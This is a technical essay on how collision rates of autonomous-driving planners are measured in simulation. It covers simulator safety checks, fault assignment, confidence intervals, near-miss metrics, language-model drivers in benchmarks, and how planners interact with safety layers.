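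Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) reported the same collision rates of 2 to 4% in a shorter preliminary paper, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, before the rules existed. They called the lack of a collision-free guarantee "prohibitive" for real roads, so they planned a lower layer that would carry out the policy's actions safely.

The policy could brake at no more than 2 m/s², while the rules could brake at up to d_max, which the longer paper defines only as the car's maximum feasible deceleration. If d_max was higher than 2 m/s², the rules let the car brake harder as well as make better decisions. To slow from 21 to 16 m/s behind a steady leader, a car needs about 6.3 m of spare gap at 2 m/s², but only 2.8 m at 4.5 m/s². Some of the 11 collisions may therefore be due to the short list of actions the policy could choose from.

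The later experiments in the longer paper show how easily masking can return. Makantasis and colleagues added errors of up to 10% to the measured positions of other cars, then added trucks and motorcycles, and then rain. The rules stayed on throughout, and the car never collided. They describe the policy as robust to measurement errors, but these runs can't show whether the policy coped with the errors or the rules compensated for them.

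The preliminary paper includes results with the rules off, from a simpler simulator that the researchers built themselves. In the densest traffic, the car had 2 collisions in 100 scenarios with exact measurements and 3 or 4 with measurement errors of 5 to 15%. In traffic half as dense, collisions rose from 0 to 1 once the errors reached 10%. These differences are tiny and come from a different simulator, but a test with the rules on might not have shown them.

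### What else can prevent a collision

Makantasis and colleagues used an action mask in both training and testing, so the policy had some protection even in the runs without rules. The mask removed undesirable lane changes, such as those that would cause an immediate collision, before the policy could choose them. The ego vehicle changed lanes about twice per scenario, so the mask had many opportunities to affect its choices, but the reported results don't show how often it removed an option the policy would have chosen. The rates of 2 to 4% therefore measure the policy and the mask together, and the policy alone might have done worse.

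The best reply is that the mask is part of the planner. A planner may contain hand-written rules, and this mask could be deployed with the policy in a real car, whose sensors can detect a vehicle in the next lane. SUMO's checks, by contrast, exist only in the simulator and can use information that a real car would not have. On this view, it is right to switch off SUMO's checks and keep the mask when testing the planner.

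But the same reply applies to the safety rules, which also use only positions and speeds that the car can sense and could also be deployed with the policy. The collision rate is 2 to 4% if the planner is the policy plus the mask, and 0% if it also includes the rules. Both figures are correct, so authors have to say which components they count as the planner before crediting it with a collision rate.

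Other systems put a protective layer between the planner and the car's motion. In *SARAD* (2026), a small language model estimates how likely each proposed action is to end in a collision. If the estimate is too high, the system switches to fixed rules that brake, keep the lane or restore a minimum distance. If such a layer is still running when SUMO's checks are off, the collision rate measures the planner and the layer together.

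An evaluator can check whether the output of each component that alters a command depends on other road users. If it does, the component may be doing part of the planner's work and hiding its errors. For example, a controller that brakes because the car ahead is close can compensate for a planner that has overlooked that car. A controller that limits acceleration to what the engine can deliver can't hide this error, because it would do the same on an empty road.

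Changing a single parameter may not remove the protection either. *PeRP* (2023), a study of driving advice that reduces congestion, set the ego vehicle's minimum gap in SUMO to zero so that the policy had to learn to avoid the car ahead. A collision ended the run with no reward. But unless the safe-speed check is also off, SUMO still slows the car behind its leader, just without the extra gap, so the policy doesn't have to learn to avoid it.

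### Whose fault, and whose brakes

The third step of the argument assigns blame for collisions, and the highway study supports it fairly well. When SUMO drove the ego vehicle through the same kinds of traffic, it had no collisions in 800 scenarios. It used its default lane changes in 400 of them and the background cars' restricted lane changes in the other 400. The background traffic therefore didn't produce collisions by itself. The policy also braked gently enough for a car following at a safe speed to cope.

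An experiment in the researchers' own simulator supports the same conclusion. They compared the policy with dynamic programming, which had the same seven actions but computed the best possible path from full knowledge of how the other cars would move. In the densest traffic, the policy had 2 collisions in 100 scenarios and dynamic programming had none. The two collisions were therefore avoidable, which is good evidence that the policy was at fault.

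Blame for a collision is less clear when background cars react poorly. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a revision of a benchmark for planners, criticizes background cars that respond only to the vehicle directly ahead. Such a car may ignore an ego vehicle merging from the side until the ego vehicle is in its lane. A human driver might have seen the merge coming and made room, so a collision there is partly due to the traffic model.

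The more serious problem is that even if every collision is the ego vehicle's fault, a run without one may not be to its credit, because other cars may have braked to avoid it. Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind a slow car at 16 m/s and pulls out 15 m in front of a car traveling at 25 m/s. A SUMO driver with a time step of 0.1 s reacts almost at once. It closes 0.9 m before it brakes and, at 4.5 m/s², another 9 m while it slows to 16 m/s. About 5 m remain, so SUMO records no collision. A human who took 1.5 s to react would close 13.5 m before braking and would need another 4.5 m even at 9 m/s², and so would hit the ego vehicle.

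In this example, the ego vehicle's safety depends on the driver behind braking. The policy without rules could make such a lane change if the mask didn't remove it, but the second safety rule forbids it because the car behind is faster. Other drivers' braking therefore probably contributes less to the 0% result with the rules than to the safe runs without rules.

*LitSim* (2024) shows that a planner's collision rate can fall by about two-thirds because the simulator's other cars get better at avoiding conflicts. LitSim replays recorded traffic and takes control of a background car when that car is about to conflict with the ego vehicle. In one case from a US highway, the recorded car couldn't respond to the ego vehicle's lane change and hit it. LitSim made the background car slow down instead. The collision rate was 10.29% without LitSim's prediction and control components and 3.53% with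 the full system. Predicting the vehicles' movements jointly accounted for nearly all of the improvement, bringing the rate down to 3.73% without the control component. Average progress hardly changed.

Defenders of the design can reply that real drivers brake for each other too. A planner that never relied on other drivers would struggle to merge into heavy traffic, so some reliance is part of normal driving. And if two planners face the same traffic, both can rely on it, which makes the comparison between them fairer than either collision rate alone. This is a good reply if the simulated drivers react about as well as real ones, but SUMO's drivers often react faster, and a planner that cuts in aggressively gains more from that than a cautious one.

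Makantasis and colleagues' own simulator offers a partial test of borrowing, because its other cars held a constant speed and never braked for the ego vehicle. The policy they trained there had no collisions in 300 scenarios at the three lower traffic densities, so it could evidently avoid collisions without help. But the other cars entered at 12 to 17 m/s, and the ego vehicle's desired speed was 21 m/s, so few of them would have come up fast from behind, where borrowing matters most.

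Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on other vehicles directly in *VehicleArena*. Language models drove cars in SUMO while dealing with passengers' requests. The researchers ran each scene once with SUMO driving the ego vehicle and once with a language model driving it, keeping the rest of the setup the same. They compared how many of the other vehicles collided, failed to arrive in time or lost time, without letting one vehicle's gain offset another's delay.

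In the scenes where several language models shared the road, every model tested as the ego driver reduced the share of other vehicles that arrived in time. GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from OpenAI, had no collisions of its own in the 112 tasks, but in the tasks with a single language-model driver, it disrupted surrounding traffic the most overall, mainly through delays and missed arrivals. Some of this disruption was due to its average speed of only 11.4 km/h, since a slow car delays others even if nobody has to brake hard to avoid it. How hard the cars behind had to brake would be a more direct measure of how much it relied on them to prevent collisions.

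### A language model, its memory and its motion planner

Language-model planners raise the same questions, often with an extra component between the model and the car. *LLM-Augmented Driving Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicle* (Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026), from a group in Osaka, compared language models with trained controllers in SUMO, in scenarios with a jaywalking pedestrian and a group crossing the road. A longer Osaka study from the same year reports detailed results for pedestrian scenarios. A program describes the scene in words, the language model predicts what the pedestrian will do and makes a driving decision, and a motion planner turns that decision into smooth movement the car can physically carry out.

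The study ran each condition 50 times and counted the runs that the car completed without a collision. In a first test with a single pedestrian, Gemma3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 68% of runs without any examples to learn from. Two trained controllers succeeded in 17.7% and 42.8% of runs, but their training had included other vehicles and no pedestrians. Fifty runs can only give multiples of 2%, so the controllers' figures must come from a different number of runs. Subtracting those figures from 100% doesn't give the collision rates either, because the controllers sometimes failed by stopping too early.

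A second test gave smaller models a memory of earlier encounters with a single pedestrian. At each decision, the system searched 82 stored moments for similar ones and added those to the model's prompt.

| Planner | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74% | 92% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 76% | 68% |
| Controller trained on this scenario | 82% | – |

Memory raised Gemma3-1B's success rate from 72% to 96%, or from 36 to 48 runs out of 50. The rise from 68% to 96% does not measure the effect of memory, because the two figures come from different models. Gemma3-1B with memory also did not outperform the trained controller in every scenario. With three pedestrians, it succeeded in 88% of runs and the controller in 92%.

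Neither Osaka publication names a SUMO check that was switched off, and SUMO's safe-speed check also brakes for pedestrians. Some runs ended in collisions, but these don't show that the checks were off, since collisions can happen even with every check on. The 96% therefore can't be credited to the language model alone.

Comparing the model with and without memory is more informative. If the motion planner and the SUMO settings stayed the same, memory explains the difference, whatever those other components contributed. An active safety check would more likely have shrunk the difference than created it, by preventing some of the failures of the model without memory. The comparison with the trained controller also requires that both planners' decisions passed through the same motion planner.

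How much the motion planner contributed to the success depends on whether it reacts to pedestrians. The study describes its job as keeping the movement smooth and physically feasible. If it does nothing more, the language model is responsible for deciding to yield and doing so in time, and the motion planner determines how the car brakes. The spread from 68% to 96% among models with memory also suggests that the models' decisions mattered. The study reports no run in which a fixed rule, such as braking whenever a pedestrian is near the road, replaced the language model. Such a run would show how much of the success required a language model.

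## Collision counts, near misses and planners that barely move

Even with the checks off and fault assigned, evaluators usually record only a handful of collisions in a few hundred runs. In the highway study, with perfect background drivers, the policy collided in 2 of 100 scenarios without its safety rules and in none with them. That result alone can't show that the rules work, much less that a car would be safe on a road.

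### What a hundred runs can show

The true collision rate is the share of runs that would end in a collision if the same kind of run were repeated without limit. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 2 collisions in 100 runs, the exact interval is about 0.24% to 7%, so the policy might collide as rarely as once in 400 runs or as often as once in 14. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more collisions if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were at the top.

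After 100 runs without a collision, evaluators can calculate only an upper bound on the collision rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound after n clean runs as 3/n. The policy with rules, reported at 0%, therefore probably has a collision rate below 3%, and much of that range overlaps with the interval for the policy without rules.

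Fisher's exact test compares the two counts by calculating the p-value, the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the rules had no effect. Without an effect, the two collisions would be equally likely to fall in any two of the 200 runs, and both would fall in the same group of 100 about half the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.5, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

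| Without rules | With rules | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 0.50 |
| 3 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 0.25 |
| 4 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 0.12 |
| 11 in 400 (all conditions) | 0 in 400 | 0.0009 |

None of the highway study's four conditions gives convincing results by itself. With 100 runs in each group, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if the policy without rules had at least 6 collisions. If the true collision rates were 2% without rules and zero with them, an evaluator would need about 400 runs in each group for an 80% chance of seeing at least 6 collisions.

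The pooled result is much stronger. If the rules had no effect, each of the 11 collisions would be about equally likely to fall in either group, so all 11 falling in the same group would be about as unlikely as 11 coin tosses all landing the same way. Pooling conditions with different collision rates can mislead, but a calculation that keeps the four conditions separate gives almost the same p-value.

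The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. Makantasis and colleagues generated them randomly but don't report whether they reused the same starting traffic across conditions. If they did, one arrangement of cars could have caused several of the 11 collisions. If the collisions came from only four distinct situations, the p-value would be about 0.12. The runs also tested only one trained policy. Training the same network again from a different random start might produce a policy that collides more or less often, and more runs of the first policy wouldn't measure that variation.

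### From scenarios to miles

A 60-second scenario at about 20 m/s covers roughly 0.75 miles, so 400 scenarios add up to about 300 miles. Researchers who study real crashes usually count them per million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the US regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers read each incident's description and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own published comparison had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by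 June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Source | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported or reportable to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The policy without rules collided about once every 27 miles, while human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles. These figures are not really comparable, because the simulated road was a busy highway with much faster and slower cars, and Waymo's miles come mostly from city streets. The events differ too, since SUMO by default counts a gap of less than 2.5 m as a collision. The policy's reward function also treated getting closer than a set safe distance as a collision, and Makantasis and colleagues give no separate definition for the test runs.

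With the rules on, the policy drove 300 miles without a collision, which is too short a distance to show that it collides no more often than human drivers. By the rule of three, its true collision rate is probably below one per 100 miles, or 10,000 per million miles, but that upper bound is about 2,500 times the human rate of 4.06 per million. The policy would have to drive about 740,000 miles without a collision, or about a million scenarios, to bring the bound down to the human rate. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) gives the US death rate for 2023 as 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles, so showing that a planner is no worse would take about 240 million miles without a death, or some 320 million of these scenarios.

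Running a million scenarios on a large computer cluster would give a very precise collision rate, but only for SUMO's drivers on a straight simulated road. More runs reduce the error due to chance but don't make the simulated traffic any closer to real traffic.

Real crash data have the same problem with small counts. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on 2 crashes. The exact interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Austin could have been Waymo's best city or its worst. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Waymo's overall rate of serious crashes is also uncertain, even after 271 million miles. The published percentages imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.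 The reduction is clear, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles.

The human benchmark depends on how researchers calculate it. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77, more than twice as high. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal when comparing robotaxis with people, but it makes little difference to the conclusion about a few hundred simulated scenarios, because their upper bound is thousands of times too high.

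### Near misses

Because collisions are rare, evaluators also count near misses, which happen more often and so give more data from the same runs. If one planner had 20 near misses in 100 runs and another had 5, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.50 if the first had 2 collisions and the second had none.

The usual measure is time to collision, which *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, traces to Hayward (1972). It is the time left until two road users collide if both keep their current path and speed. For a car closing on the one ahead, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

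TTC = g / (v_e − v_l),

where g is the distance between the bumpers, v_e is the ego vehicle's speed and v_l is the leader's. In the earlier car-following example, with 17.5 m between the bumpers and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the time to collision is about 4.4 s. If the ego vehicle is no faster than the leader, the time to collision is infinite or undefined.

*AgentDrive* (2026), a set of driving scenarios written by language models, labels a run unsafe if its lowest time to collision is under 0.5 s and a near miss if it is under 1 s. Its formula uses the difference between the two cars' positions, so the result depends on which point of each car the position refers to. SUMO reports the position of the front bumper, so subtracting these positions would include the length of the car in front, about 5 m. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, this would add a full second and make every near miss look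 safe.

Evaluators also report the minimum gap, the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user during a run. SUMO has a different setting with the same name. Calculating the minimum gap requires no assumptions about how road users will move, but it ignores speed. A gap of 2 m is normal in a queue at a traffic light but very dangerous at 20 m/s.

Time to collision accounts for speed but misses tailgating. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 3 m behind a leader and both drive at 20 m/s. The time to collision is infinite. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s², the cars touch after one second, before many human drivers would have started to brake. The highway study's rule for following a leader has the same weakness.

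The measure also gives false alarms, because it doesn't account for braking that has already begun. A car rolling at 2 m/s toward a queue 1.5 m away has a time to collision of 0.75 s. AgentDrive would class this as a near miss, although gentle braking at 2 m/s² stops the car within 1 m.

A single time-to-collision threshold also treats slow and fast approaches alike. *HERMES* describes another measure, the lowest deceleration that would avoid the collision. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, this is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, or the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With one second to collision, a car closing at 4 m/s has to brake at 2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. A car closing at 20 m/s with the same time left has to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than SUMO's default emergency limit of 9 m/s².

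AgentDrive's formula uses only the nearest vehicle in front, so at a junction it would miss a car coming from the side. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. They have also extended time to collision to sideways movement, as in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025), which covers sideswipes as well as rear-end collisions.

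Even a well-chosen measure doesn't convert directly into a crash rate. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the most severe near misses and extends it to the point of collision. This requires severe near misses to occur as they would in real traffic. In a typical SUMO test, the background cars still have their checks on, so they brake early and prevent many of the worst near misses. Extending the curve from such data could easily make the planner look safer than it is. Near misses are useful for comparing planners in the same traffic, but a simulated near-miss rate is weak evidence about crashes on real roads unless someone has checked how the two are related there.

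### Planners that barely move

The easiest way for a planner to avoid both collisions and near misses is to not move. When designing their reward, Makantasis and colleagues warned that too small a penalty for missing the desired speed would produce a very slow policy, or even one that stops the car. A stopped car is especially safe in SUMO, because the background traffic brakes for it. It is less safe on real roads, where the Waymo vehicle was standing still in 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted.

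Yang and colleagues tested nine models on 112 tasks in VehicleArena, the benchmark in which language models drive and also serve passengers. In 80 of the tasks, the ego vehicle was the only car with a language-model driver, and in the other 32 it shared the road with three cars driven by Qwen3.8-27B. To count as having arrived, the ego vehicle had to reach its destination by a deadline without colliding or taking a route it couldn't complete.

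| Model | Arrived, single-agent | Arrived, multi-agent | Mean speed (km/h) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.0% | 65.6% | 19.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62.5% | 56.3% | 19.0 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 51.3% | 40.6% | 18.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 18.5 | 3 |
| MIMO-V2.6-Pro | 40.0% | 62.5% | 16.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.3% | 40.6% | 16.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.3% | 25.0% | 14.8 | 18 |
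| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.0% | 9.4% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.5% | 18.8% | 14.3 | 27 |

GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions, but its arrival rates correspond to only 16 of the 80 single-agent tasks and 3 of the 32 multi-agent ones. It probably drove too slowly. Based on the average route length and time limit, a car needs to average about 16 km/h to finish a typical single-agent task in time and about 14 km/h for a multi-agent one, and GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 11.4 km/h. Avoiding collisions evidently didn't require driving that slowly, since MIMO-V2.6-Pro also had none and arrived in twice as many single-agent tasks and nearly seven times as many multi-agent ones.

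The collision counts can't separate the better models. Fisher's test comparing 0 with 3 collisions in 112 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.25. All 112 routes together are only about 24 miles long, so even completing every one without a collision would be very little evidence about rare crashes. Chance can't plausibly explain the much larger gap between these models and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had 27 collisions. Yang and colleagues ran each model three times per task, but the published arrival rates all match whole numbers of tasks, so it is unclear how they combined the three runs.

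VehicleArena also has a driving score, which starts at 100 and loses 15 points for a near miss with a vehicle and 20 for one with a pedestrian. An at-fault collision or a red-light violation reduces it to zero. For pedestrians, the score uses the actual clearance and the car's speed rather than predicted arrival times alone, which avoids some of the false alarms described above. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest driving score in the multi-agent tasks, 87.2, but arrived in fewer than one in ten of them. The score deducts points for unjustified stops and slow starts at green lights but not for driving too slowly, so a model can crawl until the deadline and lose few points.

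Passengers caused some of the missed deadlines. A second language model played the passenger and sometimes asked for a gentler ride, for example at 20 km/h in fog. When Yang and colleagues removed the passenger from the ego vehicle, Kimi-K3's overall arrival rate rose from 48.2% to 59.8% and GLM-5.3-Flash's from 50.0% to 63.4%. In about 40% of the tasks that these two models completed only without a passenger, the run with a passenger had included a request to drive slowly, a matching speed command and a missed deadline. A deadline missed because the model followed such a request isn't necessarily a sign of bad driving. Yang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with GPT-5.6-Sol, so it is unknown how much of its slowness came from passenger requests.

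### Matched runs with SUMO's driver

The deadline comes from a reference run with SUMO driving the ego vehicle. Yang and colleagues took the time when the last of the required SUMO-controlled vehicles arrived, or the time of a scheduled event, such as a change in the weather, if that came later. They then normally added 10 seconds. The arrival rate therefore measures whether a model can roughly keep up with SUMO's traffic, although SUMO's driver receives no passenger requests to slow down.

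The researchers also used the reference runs to measure how each model affected surrounding vehicles. In the multi-agent tasks, Qwen3.8-27B raised these vehicles' collision rate the most. The rate was lower with Qwen3.8-Max driving than with SUMO, although the published chart shows the improvement as zero.

The delay figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. They include increases in delay but not decreases, so random variation counts as harm. If a vehicle is equally likely to arrive 3 seconds earlier or 3 seconds later for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle, the measure records an average delay of 1.5 seconds. Such variation is likely in the multi-agent tasks because the three other language-model drivers choose their words, and so their actions, partly at random. Running the SUMO reference twice and comparing the runs would show how much delay the measure records when nothing has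 changed. The comparison of arrival rates doesn't have this bias because it counts both gains and losses, which can cancel out.

SUMO's driver, which Yang and colleagues call an "oracle", is more a convenient reference than a model of good driving. Liang noted, among other shortcomings, that SUMO's drivers don't swerve round obstacles as people do. A language model that drives more like a person could therefore disturb SUMO's traffic when it wouldn't disturb real traffic, or the reverse.

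### Which checks acted on the ego vehicle

The paper doesn't state which speed mode or lane-change mode it used in SUMO, so readers have to work out from its appendices which safety checks were on. The instructions for the language-model driver are fairly detailed. SUMO applies speed commands within the car's limits on acceleration and braking, so a model can't stop the car instantly. The car can also take only the turns that its current lane allows. The model is responsible for obeying red lights, speed limits and right of way, and the simulator only records violations.

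It is less certain what happens when another car is in the way. The instructions include no command for following a leader or yielding, so the model has to do both by choosing speeds. They also include a warning that a collision can occur during a lane change. These details suggest that neither the safe-speed check nor SUMO's check on lane changes protected the ego vehicle. However, the main text describes nearby road users as a possible constraint on a requested lane change. As with the Osaka studies, the collisions alone don't show which checks were on. VehicleArena most likely kept the physical limits and removed most or all of the collision checks, much like mode 102. Publishing the two mode numbers would show whether it did.

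If that reading is right, the reference runs differ from the tested runs in the driver's inputs and how often they are updated, as well as in the quality of the driver. SUMO's driver receives the exact positions and speeds of the cars around it and applies its safe-speed rule at every step. The language model uses camera images and any radar or lidar the car has, and by default it receives new observations only once a second.

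The simulation gives the language model one large advantage by waiting for its commands, which take effect before the next 0.1 s step however long they took to produce. A real car at 19 km/h would travel more than 5 m during each second of computation, so these collision counts leave out any crash that a slow response would have caused.

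## Why the planner's safety and the safeguard's do not simply add up

A collision rate measured with the checks off describes the planner alone, while a deployed car would normally also have safeguards such as automatic emergency braking. Testing the planner and the safeguard separately doesn't reliably predict how often the whole car will collide, because the safeguard's effect can depend on which planner it works with. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose a planner collides in 4% of runs, and a safeguard prevented 90% of collisions in tests with a different planner. Combining these figures gives a collision rate of 0.4% for the whole car, but the actual rate may be higher if this planner gets into trouble in ways that the safeguard handles much worse.

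### A formula and a reversal

Suppose an evaluator runs each scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with the planner alone and once with the safeguard added. The planner alone collides in a share *a* of the runs, and the safeguard prevents a share *c* of those collisions. The safeguard can also cause new collisions, for instance by braking hard for no reason in front of a close follower. Let *h* be the share of all runs in which this happens. The collision rate of the whole system is then

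a(1 − c) + h.

This example assumes for now that h = 0. With the checks off, planner A collides in 5% of runs (a = 5%) and planner B in 3% (a = 3%). The safeguard prevents 90% of A's collisions (c = 0.9) but only half of B's (c = 0.5), so the full system collides in 0.5% of runs with A and 1.5% with B. B therefore collides less often than A with the checks off, but three times as often in the full system. The safeguard would have to prevent about 83% of B's collisions for B to match A.

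An ordinary safeguard could produce these numbers. Suppose an emergency brake prevents every rear-end collision and no side collisions.

| Planner | Rear-end collisions | Side collisions | Total, checks off | Total with the brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |

B's whole advantage is in rear-end collisions, which the brake would have prevented anyway.

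B loses only because it has more side collisions than A. If a safeguard causes no collisions, and the share it prevents of each type is the same for both planners, a planner with fewer collisions of every type will still have fewer with the safeguard on. Evaluators can therefore get some warning that the ranking might reverse if they sort the collisions by type, as well as counting them, in a test with the checks off.

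The types have to be fairly narrow, because timing matters as much as direction. A car moving at 14 m/s toward a stopped one needs about 11 m to stop at 9 m/s². If the brake acts one second before the car would hit, the car has 14 m and stops in time. If it acts half a second before, the car has 7 m and hits the other at about 8.4 m/s. Without the brake, both would be rear-end collisions, but a planner that notices hazards late, or cuts into short gaps, produces more of the collisions that braking can't prevent.

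Side collisions are harder to prevent by braking. An emergency brake that monitors only the road ahead won't react when the ego vehicle drifts into a car beside it. Even if it did, the ego vehicle would have to fall back about 5 m, a car length, to get clear. Braking at 9 m/s², that takes about a second if the other car holds its speed. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), side collisions were the hardest category for both learned planners tested, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. If other learned planners have the same weakness, a safeguard that only brakes will help them less than you would expect from its record with other drivers.

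### A measured reversal

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for such a reversal in CARLA and found one. They trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages of training, giving five planners, C1 to C5. Their safeguard used a laser scanner to estimate the distance and speed of objects ahead and braked when the car was getting too close to stop. It had no learned parts and stayed the same throughout.

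Each planner drove 600 scenarios at each of four traffic levels. The researchers first recorded every drive without the safeguard, until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the planner's recorded actions and let the safeguard brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The table compares C2 with C5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, alone: C2 / C5 | Share prevented: C2 / C5 | Crashes per km with safeguard: C2 / C5 |
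|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

At every level, C5 was safer than C2 without the safeguard and less safe with it. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither planner had the safeguard, but 18% more often when both did. Someone who measured the safeguard's effect on C2 and assumed the same effect for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km, but the actual average was 0.174.

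The last column counts the crashes that the safeguard failed to prevent, and C5 had more of these per kilometer than C2. C5 must therefore have become worse at something while improving overall. If it had only learned to avoid the easy crashes, leaving the hard ones, the safeguard would have prevented a smaller share of crashes, which would explain C5's lower coverage, but the full system wouldn't have become worse.

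The result in default traffic is weak, since the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could come from rounding alone. The other three gaps are larger and all in the same direction, but Terrosi and colleagues give no crash counts from which to calculate their uncertainty. The reversal also doesn't hold throughout their data. C5 crashed less often than C1 both alone and with the safeguard, although the safeguard prevented a smaller share of C5's crashes.

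All five planners crashed at least once every few kilometers. The researchers present their result as proof that reversals can happen, but they don't estimate how common reversals are in real cars. Even the possibility means a company that has thoroughly tested its safeguard can't assume its test results still hold after it updates the planner.

### Collisions that the safeguard causes

In the experiment, h was zero by design, because the safeguard could brake only in the last two seconds before an otherwise certain crash and so could not cause one in a safe run. Terrosi and colleagues point out that in real traffic, braking on a false alarm could get the car hit from behind. They add that a planner might learn bold maneuvers that it would complete safely on its own but that trigger risky emergency braking by the safeguard. So h can depend on the planner, just as c does.

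A fixed h also matters more as planners improve. Suppose a safeguard has c = 0.9 and h = 0.1%. It cuts a planner's collision rate from a = 5% to 0.6%. But if the planner collides in only 0.1% of runs, the safeguard prevents collisions in 0.09% of runs and causes them in 0.1%, so the car would be slightly safer without it. These numbers are invented, and the values for real emergency brakes depend on their sensors and on when they are allowed to act.

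Evaluators can't calculate c and h from two collision rates alone. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a learned planner from Toyota's self-driving division with and without a rule-based fallback layer. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a drop of 95%. If the layer caused none of the remaining collisions, c is 95%. If it caused 2 of the 4.6, it must have prevented about 97% of the planner's own collisions. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need matched runs, which show whether each collision also happened without the layer. The simulation also made h look small, because the other vehicles slowed down to avoid collisions.

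### When a safeguard makes planners look alike

The fallback layer also interacts with the planner in a more welcome way, by helping bad planners most. Vitelli and colleagues trained versions of the planner on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of human driving. Without the layer, training on less than 50 hours led to far more collisions. With it, all the versions had collision rates close to zero.

It could do this because it covers much more than an emergency brake does. It checks whether each planned path would hit other road users at their predicted positions, run a red light, violate right of way, leave the road or require physically impossible movements. If a path fails, the layer replaces it with the most similar safe path from a set of candidates that keep speed, keep distance or stop. When a safeguard catches more kinds of error, it matters less which kind a planner makes.

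The researchers conclude that they can safely deploy even immature planners with the layer. "Close to zero" is too imprecise to support that conclusion or to rank planners. Rates of 4.6 and 9.2 collisions per 1,000 miles would both look close to zero on a chart that also includes 91.5, even though the second is twice the first.

The layer also didn't limit how close the car could drive to a lane boundary. In one simulated case, the planner had moved close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer couldn't keep a comfortable distance. A planner that habitually drives near that line would have this problem more often than one that stays in the middle of its lane. The layer also slowed the car's progress. With it, the car fell well behind the recorded human driver 277.0 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 213.9 without it.

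A safeguard that communicates with the planner also depends on how the planner responds. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer can alert the planner to an obstacle that the planner has missed. In the nuPlan simulator, the planner sometimes used this information to start a lane change early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In CARLA, the planner replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early. The two simulators differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the planner. Completed runs also don't measure safety directly, since a car that stops early may still be safe.

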